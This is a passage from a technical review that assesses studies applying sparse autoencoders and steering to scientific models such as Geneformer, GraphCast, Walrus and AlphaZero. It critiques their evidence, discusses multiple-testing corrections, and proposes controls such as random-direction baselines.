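This is better evidence than a match alone because it shows that the later layers respond to the features, but it is weaker evidence that the names are right. A feature is named after the genes on which it is most active, and switching it off has a direct effect only where it was active. The named genes should therefore show more disruption even if the name is a coincidence. A stricter test would compare the named genes with other genes on which the feature was equally active.

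A high ratio also doesn't always mean a large effect. The top feature had a ratio of 114.5 but changed the output at its own genes by only 0.21 on average. A feature for the machinery of cell division changed the output at its own genes by 2.80, but its ratio was 7.6 because it affected other genes as well. For scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, so switching off a feature typically affected its named genes no more than others. This result is weak evidence, because Kendiukhov had not kept the cells' real activity levels and gave every gene the same value.

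### Lowering the activity of transcription factors

The decisive test used a public dataset of living K562 cells treated with CRISPRi, a technique that lowers the activity of a chosen gene, for genes across the genome. Kendiukhov chose 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database. For each gene, Kendiukhov ran 20 treated cells through Geneformer and counted a feature as responding if its activation differed clearly from that in untreated cells. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov then checked whether the top genes of the responding features included more of the factor's known targets than expected by chance.

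Lowering a gene's expression changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%) produced a response specific to their known targets, well below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. To check whether the leukaemia cells (K562) were too uniform, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of these and other human cells and repeated the test.

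| Cells used to train the SAE | Layer | Factors with a specific response |
|---|---|---|
| K562 only | 11 | 3 of 48 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 of 48 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 of 48 |
| Mixed | 11 | 5 of 48 |
| Mixed | 17 | 1 of 48 |

The five factors in the best mixed layer include none of the original three. Both numbers are close to what chance would produce, since a test with a 5% false-positive rate would pass two or three of 48 factors. On this evidence, the few successes do not suggest that Geneformer has learned any gene regulation.

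The test could easily miss regulatory relationships that the model has learned, so it is weak evidence that the model has learned none. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each gene, and each feature contributed 20 genes to the comparison, so the method could look for a factor's targets among only about 50 genes. TRRUST also lists only a fraction of the real targets, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. A useful control would apply the same comparison to the measured gene activity in the treated cells, without any model. If the known targets did not stand out there either, no model could have passed the test.

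The conclusion that Geneformer is the bottleneck goes too far, because the mixed-cell control changed only the data on which the SAE was trained. The number of active entries, the 20 treated cells per gene and the incomplete database stayed the same, and any of them could have limited the result. Kendiukhov ran this part of the study only on Geneformer, so the results don't cover regulation in scGPT. An earlier analysis of attention weights, the numbers that control how much each gene influences another inside these models, also found co-expression but no unique information about regulation. This agreement adds some support, but the same person did both studies.

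### Links between features

A companion preprint by Kendiukhov (2026), *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, traces how features affect one another. Switching off 120 well-annotated Geneformer features and measuring the features in later layers gave 52,116 strong links. When both features in a link had annotations, they shared at least one database term 52.9% of the time. Kendiukhov argues that this is far above chance because the databases contain thousands of terms. However, a single shared term is easy to find, since many terms overlap and the switched-off features were chosen for their rich annotation. One pair of features shared 113 terms.

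A feature's name can also change how its links to other features are interpreted. In the original study, feature 3717 of Geneformer's first layer is labeled as representing the cell cycle. In the companion study, the feature with that number is labeled as representing DNA repair, and its strong link to a feature for the kinetochore (the structure by which a dividing cell pulls its chromosomes apart) is presented as an example of DNA damage halting cell division. Under the original name, the link connects two features for cell division. Both names can be correct matches, because genes active in dividing cells appear in many database entries, but only "DNA repair" suggests a causal explanation for the link.

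The claim that 80% of these links are inhibitory is also easy to misread, because Kendiukhov calls a link inhibitory when switching off the source lowers the target. In biology, removing an inhibitor raises its target, so most of these links would count as supporting ones. In the companion study's check against CRISPRi data, the predicted direction of change was correct in 56.4% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Kendiukhov takes this, too, as a sign of co-expression.

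Both studies are single-author preprints. Kendiukhov has published the trained SAEs and the code for the original study, so other researchers can add the missing controls without starting from scratch.

### Why a database match is weak evidence

Each feature is tested against thousands of database entries, so some matches will occur by chance. Kendiukhov applies a standard correction that limits the expected share of false matches to 5%, but its effect depends on how the tests are grouped. If the correction is applied separately for each feature in each of five databases, a meaningless feature has up to a 5% chance of a match in each database, and up to about a 23% chance of a match in at least one. A single correction across all features and databases would be stricter.

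Biologists have studied some genes far more than others, so a feature that responds to well-known genes will match many database entries, while an equally real feature for obscure genes will match none. The average matched feature in Geneformer has about eight matches, partly because databases list the same process at several levels of detail. The models inherit a related bias from their training data. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) describes how public sequence collections over-represent some species and types of sequence. If the same familiar proteins dominate both a model's training data and the database, a high match rate shows mainly that the model represents familiar biology.

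Uneven coverage also makes unmatched features hard to interpret. Kendiukhov reports that 95–98.5% of Geneformer's unmatched features tend to be active together with matched ones. This is weak evidence that they carry related biology, because the groups used for the comparison contain 96–99.5% of all features and, as Kendiukhov concedes, almost any feature would have landed in one. Only 2–3% of the unmatched features formed clusters of their own with similar genes, and these are a more promising place to look for something new.

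The most important missing control is a random baseline. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so even a random direction in Geneformer's activations may pick out related genes. The match rate is highest in Geneformer's first layer, at 58.6%, where the network has had the fewest steps in which to combine information from the whole cell. Partly random SAEs came close to trained ones on several standard tests of language models, so they might do well here too.

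The check would take little work. A researcher could draw random directions in the same layer, take the 20 genes that lie furthest along each, and run the same database search, then repeat the search with SAEs trained on a Geneformer with random weights. If random directions matched 45% of the time, the 52.4% for SAE features would be very weak evidence that the SAE had found groups of genes that belong together. The evidence would be strong if random directions matched only 5% of the time, although a knockdown experiment would still be needed to show which of the genes controls the others.

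## Uses in chemistry, physics, earth science and astronomy

Many concepts in the physical sciences are measured quantities, whereas a radiologist's rating of a lung nodule is a judgement that another radiologist may disagree with. For example, a laser can measure the height of a forest, and a known equation relates the wind around a hurricane to the pressure at its centre. Researchers can therefore compare a claimed concept with instrument measurements, or change it inside a model and calculate whether the result is physically possible.

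### Forest biomass from satellite images

Weighing a forest would require cutting it down, so ecologists measure tree height and trunk thickness and use equations to estimate the biomass (the dry mass of the trees in a given area). *Process-Guided Concept Bottleneck Model* (Asiyabi, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) presents a bottleneck model that follows similar steps. The model predicts canopy cover, canopy height and the number of stems per area from radar and optical satellite images of African savannas and woodlands, then computes the biomass from these values.

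No single instrument supplies all the labels a standard bottleneck model would need here. GEDI, a laser in orbit, provided height and cover for about 8.7 million image patches, while field plots provided stem counts and biomass for only 8,260. The process-guided model can learn each concept from whichever patches have a label for it. Asiyabi and colleagues kept 162 one-hectare plots for validation. They report that the process-guided model had lower error and bias than an ordinary deep network, a standard bottleneck model adapted to missing labels, and existing biomass maps.

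Height and cover are the easiest values to trust, because anyone can compare them with new laser measurements. Such a comparison would expose a large distortion, but not a small code like the one in the wing-bar example. Biomass is harder to check because its labels are estimates from equations that vary between sites. If an equation is wrong, the model can match its labels and still be wrong. The model also receives the longitude and latitude of each patch, so it could learn that a region has dense forest without using the image. Scrambling the coordinates would show how much it relies on them.

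### Molecules written as text

Chemical language models usually take molecules as input in SMILES, a notation that writes each molecule as a string of letters, such as CCO for ethanol and COC for dimethyl ether. A related notation, SMARTS, describes a piece of a molecule, such as an alcohol group, so that software can find every atom that matches. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) uses SMARTS patterns to relate SAE features to atoms and substructures. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) notes that SMILES patterns also correspond to recognisable substructures, which makes automatic labelling easier.

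These exact labels make it easy to test for the mistake that led to doubtful "zinc-binding" features in proteins. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms, but only ethanol is an alcohol. A feature for alcohols would therefore be active only on ethanol, while a feature that responds to the letter O would be active on both. The alcohol feature should also stay active if someone writes ethanol backwards, as OCC.

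*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) compares how well SAE features and the model's raw directions detect substructures, a baseline missing from the Boltz-2 study. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checks that a reconstructed activation still decodes to the original, chemically valid molecule, but this doesn't test whether the features are named correctly. Neither check can show whether a network uses an alcohol group to predict, for example, a molecule's solubility.

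### Galaxies beyond the questionnaire

Galaxy Zoo volunteers answer a fixed series of questions about pictures of galaxies, beginning with whether a galaxy is smooth or has visible features. In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) looked for concepts that these questions don't cover. They trained SAEs on two networks for images from the Euclid space telescope: Zoobot, which had learned from volunteers' answers, and a network that had learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of 3 million images.

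They compared the SAEs with principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the main directions of variation. Each feature's score is its strongest rank correlation with any Galaxy Zoo answer, ignoring the sign. The table gives the average scores.

| Features | Zoobot | Network trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 from PCA | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Top 5 from the SAE | 0.40 | 0.59 |
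| First 64 from PCA | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Top 64 from the SAE | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With five features, PCA captured the volunteers' main categories in Zoobot better than the SAE did, but with 64 features the SAE did better. The other network's high scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the strongly matched labels described image faults such as overexposed stars. Features for these faults aren't concepts about galaxies, though they could help astronomers clean their data.

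Scoring features by their agreement with existing answers also gives no credit for a new concept. Wu and Walmsley found features for two concepts the questionnaire doesn't cover, dust lanes in edge-on galaxies and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Astronomers already know about dust lanes, so that concept is missing only from the questionnaire. Measurements could help test the second feature. Comparing each galaxy's brightness through two filters gives its colour, and the distances would show whether the bluer galaxy is a neighbour of the elliptical or lies far behind it.

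### Strengthening a hurricane inside a forecast

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and takes its own forecasts as input to predict further ahead. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. GraphCast represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 numbers at each point. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 4,096 features on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers. Feature 3243 detected tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron reached 0.01.

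A feature could achieve this by detecting any strongly rotating air. To test what the feature does in the model, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength and let the forecast continue. Their procedure leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so it amounts to

**new activation = a + γ z d**

where a is the original activation at a mesh point, z is the amount of the feature there, d is its direction and γ sets the size of the change. If z is 4 and γ is 0.5, the activation moves 2 units along d. Where the feature is inactive, z is 0 and nothing changes, so the edit stays with the storm.

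They started a forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly, and applied the edit at each of 40 steps over ten days. Raising γ gave stronger winds and a lower central pressure, and lowering it weakened the storm. The path stayed roughly the same, and the storm still died out over land. At the largest setting, 0.5, the storm grew uncontrollably to a physically unrealistic strength, possibly because a stronger storm activates the feature more, which makes the next edit larger. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

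They then checked the edited forecasts against known physical relations:

- **Hydrostatic balance**, ∂p/∂z = −ρg. Pressure p falls with height z at a rate set by the air's density ρ and gravity g.
- **Conservation of mass**, ∇·u + ∂ω/∂p = 0. If the horizontal wind u brings air together, the vertical motion ω has to carry it away.
- **Gradient wind balance**, g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv. Here v is the speed of the wind circling the eye at distance r, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, and f reflects the Earth's rotation.

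The last relation is the most demanding test of a hurricane, because it ties wind to pressure. For a wind of 40 metres per second 50 km from the eye, with f at 0.00007 per second, the pressure surface must rise by about 3.5 metres per kilometre away from the eye. If the wind strengthens by 25%, to 50 metres per second, the slope must steepen by more than 50%, to about 5.5 metres per kilometre. An edit that strengthened only the winds would therefore fail this test.

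For moderate values of γ, the edited storms kept this balance well. Hydrostatic balance and conservation of mass also largely held when averaged over the field. They can't hold exactly even in an unedited forecast, because ERA5 deviates slightly from hydrostatic balance and a hurricane's strong vertical motion disturbs it further. The unedited forecast is therefore a fairer baseline than zero error.

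The result shows that the edit did more than strengthen the winds, but it is weaker evidence that feature 3243 encodes the physics of a cyclone. As MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, GraphCast learned to produce realistic weather, so its later layers might restore the balance after almost any moderate change to its activations. Changing the activations at the same mesh points by the same amount in random directions would help to distinguish these explanations. If those forecasts also stayed balanced, the balance would be little evidence that the feature encodes cyclone physics.

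### Whether the stronger storm is a better forecast

GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly hurricanes intensify, so strengthening the right feature might correct this error. Gu and Last (*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, 2026) used the same SAE to test this on seven rapidly intensifying storms. They used one feature associated with convection (warm, moist air rising in storm clouds) and one associated with vorticity (the local rotation of the air).

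Reducing each feature to its usual level for the place and season weakened the storms. The median reduction in the fall in central pressure was 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for convection and 3.0 hPa for vorticity. Reducing control features removed less than 0.1 hPa of the fall. These controls were as active as the convection features worldwide, but only about 2% as active inside the storms, so there was almost no activity to remove. Pushes of the same size in random directions are a stricter control, but Gu and Last tested them only for a group of three convection features, not for the two single features.

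Amplifying the convection feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51%, but only when the researchers chose the best amplification strength for each storm afterwards. A forecaster would have to choose it beforehand. When the researchers chose the strength for each storm using the other six, the median errors were as follows:

| Forecast | Median pressure error |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.4 hPa |
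| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 hPa |
| Simple statistical correction | 2.3 hPa |

The statistical correction adds the average error of the other six storms to the reported pressure and changes nothing else, whereas amplifying a feature changes the whole forecast storm. The vorticity result is encouraging, but all seven storms had intensified rapidly, so both methods were correcting an error whose direction was known. The same amplification might produce a false alarm for a storm that stayed weak.

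Gu and Last measured errors against ERA5, which is also imperfect. Its central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so a forecast could match ERA5 to within 3 hPa and still badly underestimate the hurricane's intensity.

Gu and Last found a GraphCast feature that has no physical meaning but affects the model's forecasts. They looked for features that stay on the same mesh points whatever the weather by shifting all the weather east or west and checking whether each feature moved with it. Six stayed put at every shift. Removing one of them raised the two-day error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a different feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. An audit that kept only features matching a measured quantity would therefore miss part of what GraphCast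 relies on.

### Adding vortices to a simulated fluid

Walrus is a foundation model trained on simulations of physical systems ranging from fluids to exploding stars. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) used simulations of two streams of fluid sliding past each other. They subtracted Walrus's average activation for smooth flow from its average for flow with vortices, which is similar to how a pattern-based CAV is computed. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations in new simulations made smooth flows develop vortices, and subtracting it removed vortices from flows that had them. A direction for diffusion blurred the boundary between the fluids, and a direction for speed made vortices form earlier.

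Some directions also worked in other systems. The speed direction made shock fronts in a gas move faster. The vortex direction turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction that contains no flowing liquid. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned an abstract representation of rotation. It might also have learned what a spiral looks like, since it processes simulations much as an image model processes pictures.

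The researchers judged mostly by eye whether the steered results were physical, and call this an open problem. Subtracting the vortex direction should have flattened the pressure field, but in one case it inverted the field instead. Averaging the direction over all positions avoided this and usually gave more natural results. Flows far from forming a vortex needed such strong steering that pressure and velocity became badly distorted.

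Simulations allow a better test than visual inspection. A researcher could run the original simulator with more diffusion and compare its output numerically with the steered output. Restarting the simulator from a steered frame would show whether an added vortex persists under the governing equations.

Checking the effects of steering against known physics requires a model output. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports control over a video model's representation of physical plausibility, but leaves generating video from the edited activations to future work. Particle physics has an unusually precise reference for such checks, because Z boson decays produce a peak at a known mass. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) reports what may be the first use of steering vectors in a generative model for particle physics.

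### Concepts spread over time, space and scale

Knab and colleagues list concepts for time-varying data among the challenges for bottleneck models. One difficulty is knowing which moment a concept refers to. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast features with an archive of 205 observed cyclones. From the eighth layer on, the feature that best matched a cyclone's current position matched its position six hours later even better. Someone who compared such a feature only with the current weather map would mistake part of the forecast for an error.

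*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) proposes following a forecast through the layers by using the model's own decoder to convert intermediate activations into physical variables. This gives maps in ordinary units without an SAE, but a model's design doesn't guarantee that its decoder can decode earlier layers correctly.

A feature can seem to represent a physical quantity only because both follow the seasons. MacMillan and Ouellette found features that followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast never receives as input. They suggest that the model infers the ice, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. A feature for very cold air over the polar oceans would also grow and shrink with the ice each year. SAEs trained on a GraphCast with random weights found yearly cycles too, so a shared cycle is weak evidence that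 a feature represents sea ice. Checking the features in years with unusually little ice for the temperature would be a better test.

Neighbouring places have similar weather, so thousands of mesh points aren't thousands of independent observations. To allow for this, Gu and Last rotated each feature's map around the globe 127 times, keeping the pattern's size, shape and latitude, and checked whether the original map matched the real weather better than the rotated ones did. When they applied the procedure to data without any real match, it still named 2.7% of the features.

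Correlated quantities make interventions harder to interpret. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each extra degree, so warming air at 70% relative humidity by 5 °C without adding moisture would lower its relative humidity to about 50%. An edit meant to change only temperature may therefore also change the chance of cloud and rain. The biomass model has a similar problem, because a user could enter a canopy height and cover that never occur together in a real forest.

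An inactive feature is easy to misread when the quantity it tracks is continuous. In Liu and colleagues' reference SAE, the main cyclone feature was weak and patchy as Hurricane Dorian developed in 2019, matched the storm's area well at its height (F1 of 0.85), and faded while the storm still existed. A forecaster who took an inactive feature to mean "no cyclone" would miss young storms. Across five random seeds, the best feature's median F1 for position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Among the four features that best matched position in each SAE, the match with position was always spread over about three or four features, but the match with the shape of the pressure field was sometimes concentrated in little more than one.

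A concept's meaning can also depend on scale. Each point of GraphCast's mesh represents about 12,000 square kilometres, while a single thundercloud may be only a few kilometres wide. Gu and Last based the name of their convection feature on its association with unusually strong rising air in the middle of the atmosphere, not on observations of individual clouds. Comparing the feature with satellite records of thunderstorms would show whether it tracks convection itself or only the broad rising motion around it.

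## When a concept in a model counts as a scientific finding

Satellite records could confirm that GraphCast's convection feature is correctly named, but that wouldn't be a discovery, because meteorologists already know about thunderstorms. Discovery is harder to establish when a feature matches nothing on record, or when a familiar concept predicts something nobody expected, because researchers then have to show that they have learned something about the world and not just about a model.

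### From a direction to a claim about nature

Suppose an SAE feature in a protein model matches no database entry. It is active on certain pairs of cysteines, and a biologist suspects these pairs bind copper. Five tests would help turn this suspicion into a finding.

| Test | In the example | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is stable | SAEs trained from other seeds contain it too | One training run produced it by accident |
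| Its description predicts new cases | In new proteins, it is active at known copper sites and not on other cysteines | The name only sounds right |
| The network uses it | Switching it off changes the structure predicted around the pair | The information is readable but has no effect |
| The pattern holds in independent data | Similar pairs bind copper in proteins that another laboratory measured | The first dataset was unusual |
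| An experiment confirms it | Replacing the cysteines stops the protein from binding copper | The pair merely accompanies the real binding site |

Different claims need different tests. The claim that the cysteines bind copper can be true even if the network doesn't use the feature and only one SAE in ten contains it. A claim about how the network works depends on the third test and doesn't need a laboratory experiment.

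The unstable zinc and kinase features in Boltz-1 are one reason not to require stability. Jedryszek and Crook also checked whether these features reappeared with new seeds as part of a shared region of the activation space, but agreement averaged only 0.13, compared with 0.36 for features that detect an amino acid. None of the results of testing the features against the database changed when they excluded the proteins the language model had used to write the descriptions, but stricter exclusions made two features untestable and put a third below the threshold. Zinc binding is well known, so these are rediscoveries, and Jedryszek and Crook note that claims beyond existing annotations may need laboratory experiments.

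Passing the early tests is no guarantee of passing the last, as the transcription-factor test of Geneformer's features showed.

### How chance produces discoveries

Researchers who test thousands of features from a large dictionary are likely to find some false links by chance. If they test 10,000 features for a link with a disease, using the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and none has a real link, about 500 will still pass because each has a 5% chance. A language model can then write a plausible description of each of these features, even though none is linked to the disease.

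One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, and the expected number of false findings falls from 500 to 0.05. Another remedy is to set part of the data aside and use it to retest the 500 findings. About 25 would pass again at the 5% level. Dividing that threshold by 500 lowers the expected number to 0.05.

Strict thresholds also discard real effects. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 features have a link, each strong enough to pass the first test 80% of the time, and the second sample is as large as the first.

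| Procedure | Real links found | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 80 | 495 |
| One test, corrected for 10,000 features | 4 | 0.05 |
| Second sample, again at 5% | 64 | 25 |
| Second sample, corrected for the 575 survivors | 10 | 0.04 |

Researchers who can tolerate a few errors often limit the expected share of false findings instead. They rank the p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 10,000. They accept the feature with that p-value and every feature ranked before it. If this procedure accepts 80 features, at most about four should be false on average.

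Features often overlap, so one chance pattern can make dozens of them pass together. The average number that pass by chance is still 500, but the number in any one study could be far higher or lower. The 2025 paper *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* addresses the general problem by pairing the generation of many hypotheses with statistical tests designed for large numbers of them. Neither a statistical correction nor a second sample removes a bias that both samples share, such as patients and healthy people coming from different clinics.

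### Hypotheses from headlines

Text is a convenient place to look for discoveries because people can read both the descriptions and the data. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that can suggest why some headlines get more clicks than others. It has three steps:

1. A language model turns each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and an SAE rewrites the embedding as a few active features.
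2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict clicks.
3. A language model describes what the headlines that activate a selected feature have in common, such as mentioning surprise or shock. The hypothesis is that headlines of this kind get more (or fewer) clicks.

According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), the second step can use any statistical model. One option is LASSO, which looks for weights β that minimise

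**Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|**

where yᵢ is the number of clicks on headline i and zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j. As in the DictXAI formula, the second term leaves few weights above or below zero, and the features that keep a weight become hypotheses.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* reports an F1 score at least 0.06 higher than those of competing methods on artificial datasets with known answers. Movva and colleagues also claim new findings about online headlines and about how the two parties' language differs in US congressional speeches.

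Because the second step picks the best of many features, the result needs to be tested on headlines that weren't used in the selection. It could also be due to a confounder. If headlines about celebrities get more clicks and also mention shock more often, "shock" could predict clicks without attracting anyone. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* adapts the second step to account for such confounders, but the researcher has to name them first. A website could find out whether shock attracts readers by randomly showing each reader one of two headlines for the same story, with or without the shock. The claim is about readers, so it doesn't matter whether the language model uses the feature.

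### The case for discovering unknowns

In *Position*, the same five researchers (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) generalize from this experience. They argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. A concept is "unknown" in their sense if the researcher can't name it as the answer beforehand. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

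Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why studies of SAEs seem to disagree. The negative results come from tasks that start with a named concept. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to detect concepts in 113 text datasets and found that SAE features did no better than the language model's own activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected them better than an SAE, and both prompting and further training were better than the SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse at detection because an imperfect reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This explanation fits the ProtSAE results, in which an ordinary SAE had lost information about protein functions.

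The positive results come from tasks in which the concept is the answer. For example, HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or counting words and topics, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. In a second example, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model writes rhymes. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active as soon as the first line was complete, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Interventions confirmed this, so the claim about the model passed the third test.

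Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do less harm in discovering concepts than in detecting known ones. Once a feature has a description, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. If "shock" doesn't predict clicks, they will find that out from the new labels. When researchers use a feature to detect a known concept, they don't relabel the data, so the feature's errors directly affect the result.

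This answers part of the objection from instability. A hypothesis that passes its own test stands, even if another seed produces a different dictionary. But later tests can only remove bad hypotheses, not recover ones the dictionary missed. After training one SAE, a researcher can claim that shock predicts clicks, but not that nothing else does. Running several seeds and testing every hypothesis they produce would help, though it would mean correcting for more tests.

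The argument is weaker against false discoveries, which Peng and colleagues don't discuss. If shocking headlines got more clicks in one dataset by chance, someone who labelled the same headlines by hand would find the same pattern. Detecting a chance result requires new headlines, because relabelling the old ones only checks whether the pattern was described correctly.

Labelling the data also requires someone who can recognise the concept in it. A reader can mark every headline that mentions shock, but not every copper site in a protein. The safeguard is therefore hardest to apply to the most novel concepts, because people understand them least.

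The distinction between known and unknown concepts helps in deciding when to try an SAE, since few other methods produce a list of candidate concepts. It doesn't prove that SAE features are sound, and Peng and colleagues cite more recent work in which SAEs do well on known concepts. SAEs with random directions would also be a useful baseline.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test a concept that nobody can put into words. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

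They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks one. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v that separates the chosen continuation from a rejected one:

**minimise Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move t**

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after move t of the chosen and rejected continuations. (A vector of zeros also satisfies this, so a working version has to demand a minimum difference.) Other positions in which the same direction separates the continuations become puzzles for that concept.

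Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first removed 97.6% of them, keeping only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in those puzzles. In the examples shown, training this version on a concept's puzzles improved its play on new puzzles more than training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The second filter kept a concept only if its direction could be reconstructed better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

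Passing the second filter is weak evidence of novelty. The directions came from AlphaZero's play, so it isn't surprising that they fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. A direction can also be rare in human games even when players know the idea behind it.

Each grandmaster then solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

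| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less certain.

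Schut and colleagues, who call their study a proof of concept, describe no control group of human players. They acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general, without learning any particular concept. To test for this, a second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult puzzles about other concepts. The AI student had a comparison of this kind, but it was more important for the humans, because they knew they were trying to find AlphaZero's moves.

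The concept the grandmasters learned is also hard to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice work. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with another from the same concept. The concept passes a test of prediction, but it doesn't yet have a description that one person could give another as an explanation.

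Whether AlphaZero itself uses the new concepts is a separate question. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, tested AlphaZero's use of known strategic themes instead.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The AI company Goodfire says it found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying Pleiades, a foundation model from Prima Mente. Pleiades analyses DNA fragments that circulate in the blood and the chemical marks on them. Goodfire's analysis suggested that the model uses the lengths of these fragments to detect Alzheimer's.

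Goodfire then trained a simple model on fragment lengths alone, which reached an AUC of 0.78. This was a sensible next step because anyone can measure fragment lengths without Pleiades or an SAE. The result shows that the lengths carry information about who has the diagnosis in these data, but not that Pleiades relies on them, since the two models could detect the same difference between patients and controls in different ways.

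The difference in DNA fragment length between Alzheimer's patients and healthy volunteers might come from how their blood samples were handled. If a sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. Suppose a memory clinic processed the patients' samples after a day and a research centre processed the volunteers' samples within an hour. Fragment length would then differ between the groups even if Alzheimer's had no effect on it. An age difference between the groups could have a similar effect. Goodfire lists confounders, limited data and doubt about which signals would carry over to new patients among the difficulties in its work with Prima Mente.

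The evidence for the fragment-length claim comes from Goodfire's own report of a pilot study. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with an 89% success rate, which rose to 97% when combined with protein markers. Those figures are for the whole model, so they don't test the claim about fragment lengths.

A biomarker only has to predict a disease, so confirming this one wouldn't require an experiment that changes the fragments. Another group could fix the simple model and its threshold before testing them on blood taken from people with memory problems before they were diagnosed. The group would have to process every sample the same way and adjust for age. Including patients with other forms of dementia would show whether fragment length indicates Alzheimer's in particular or illness in general.
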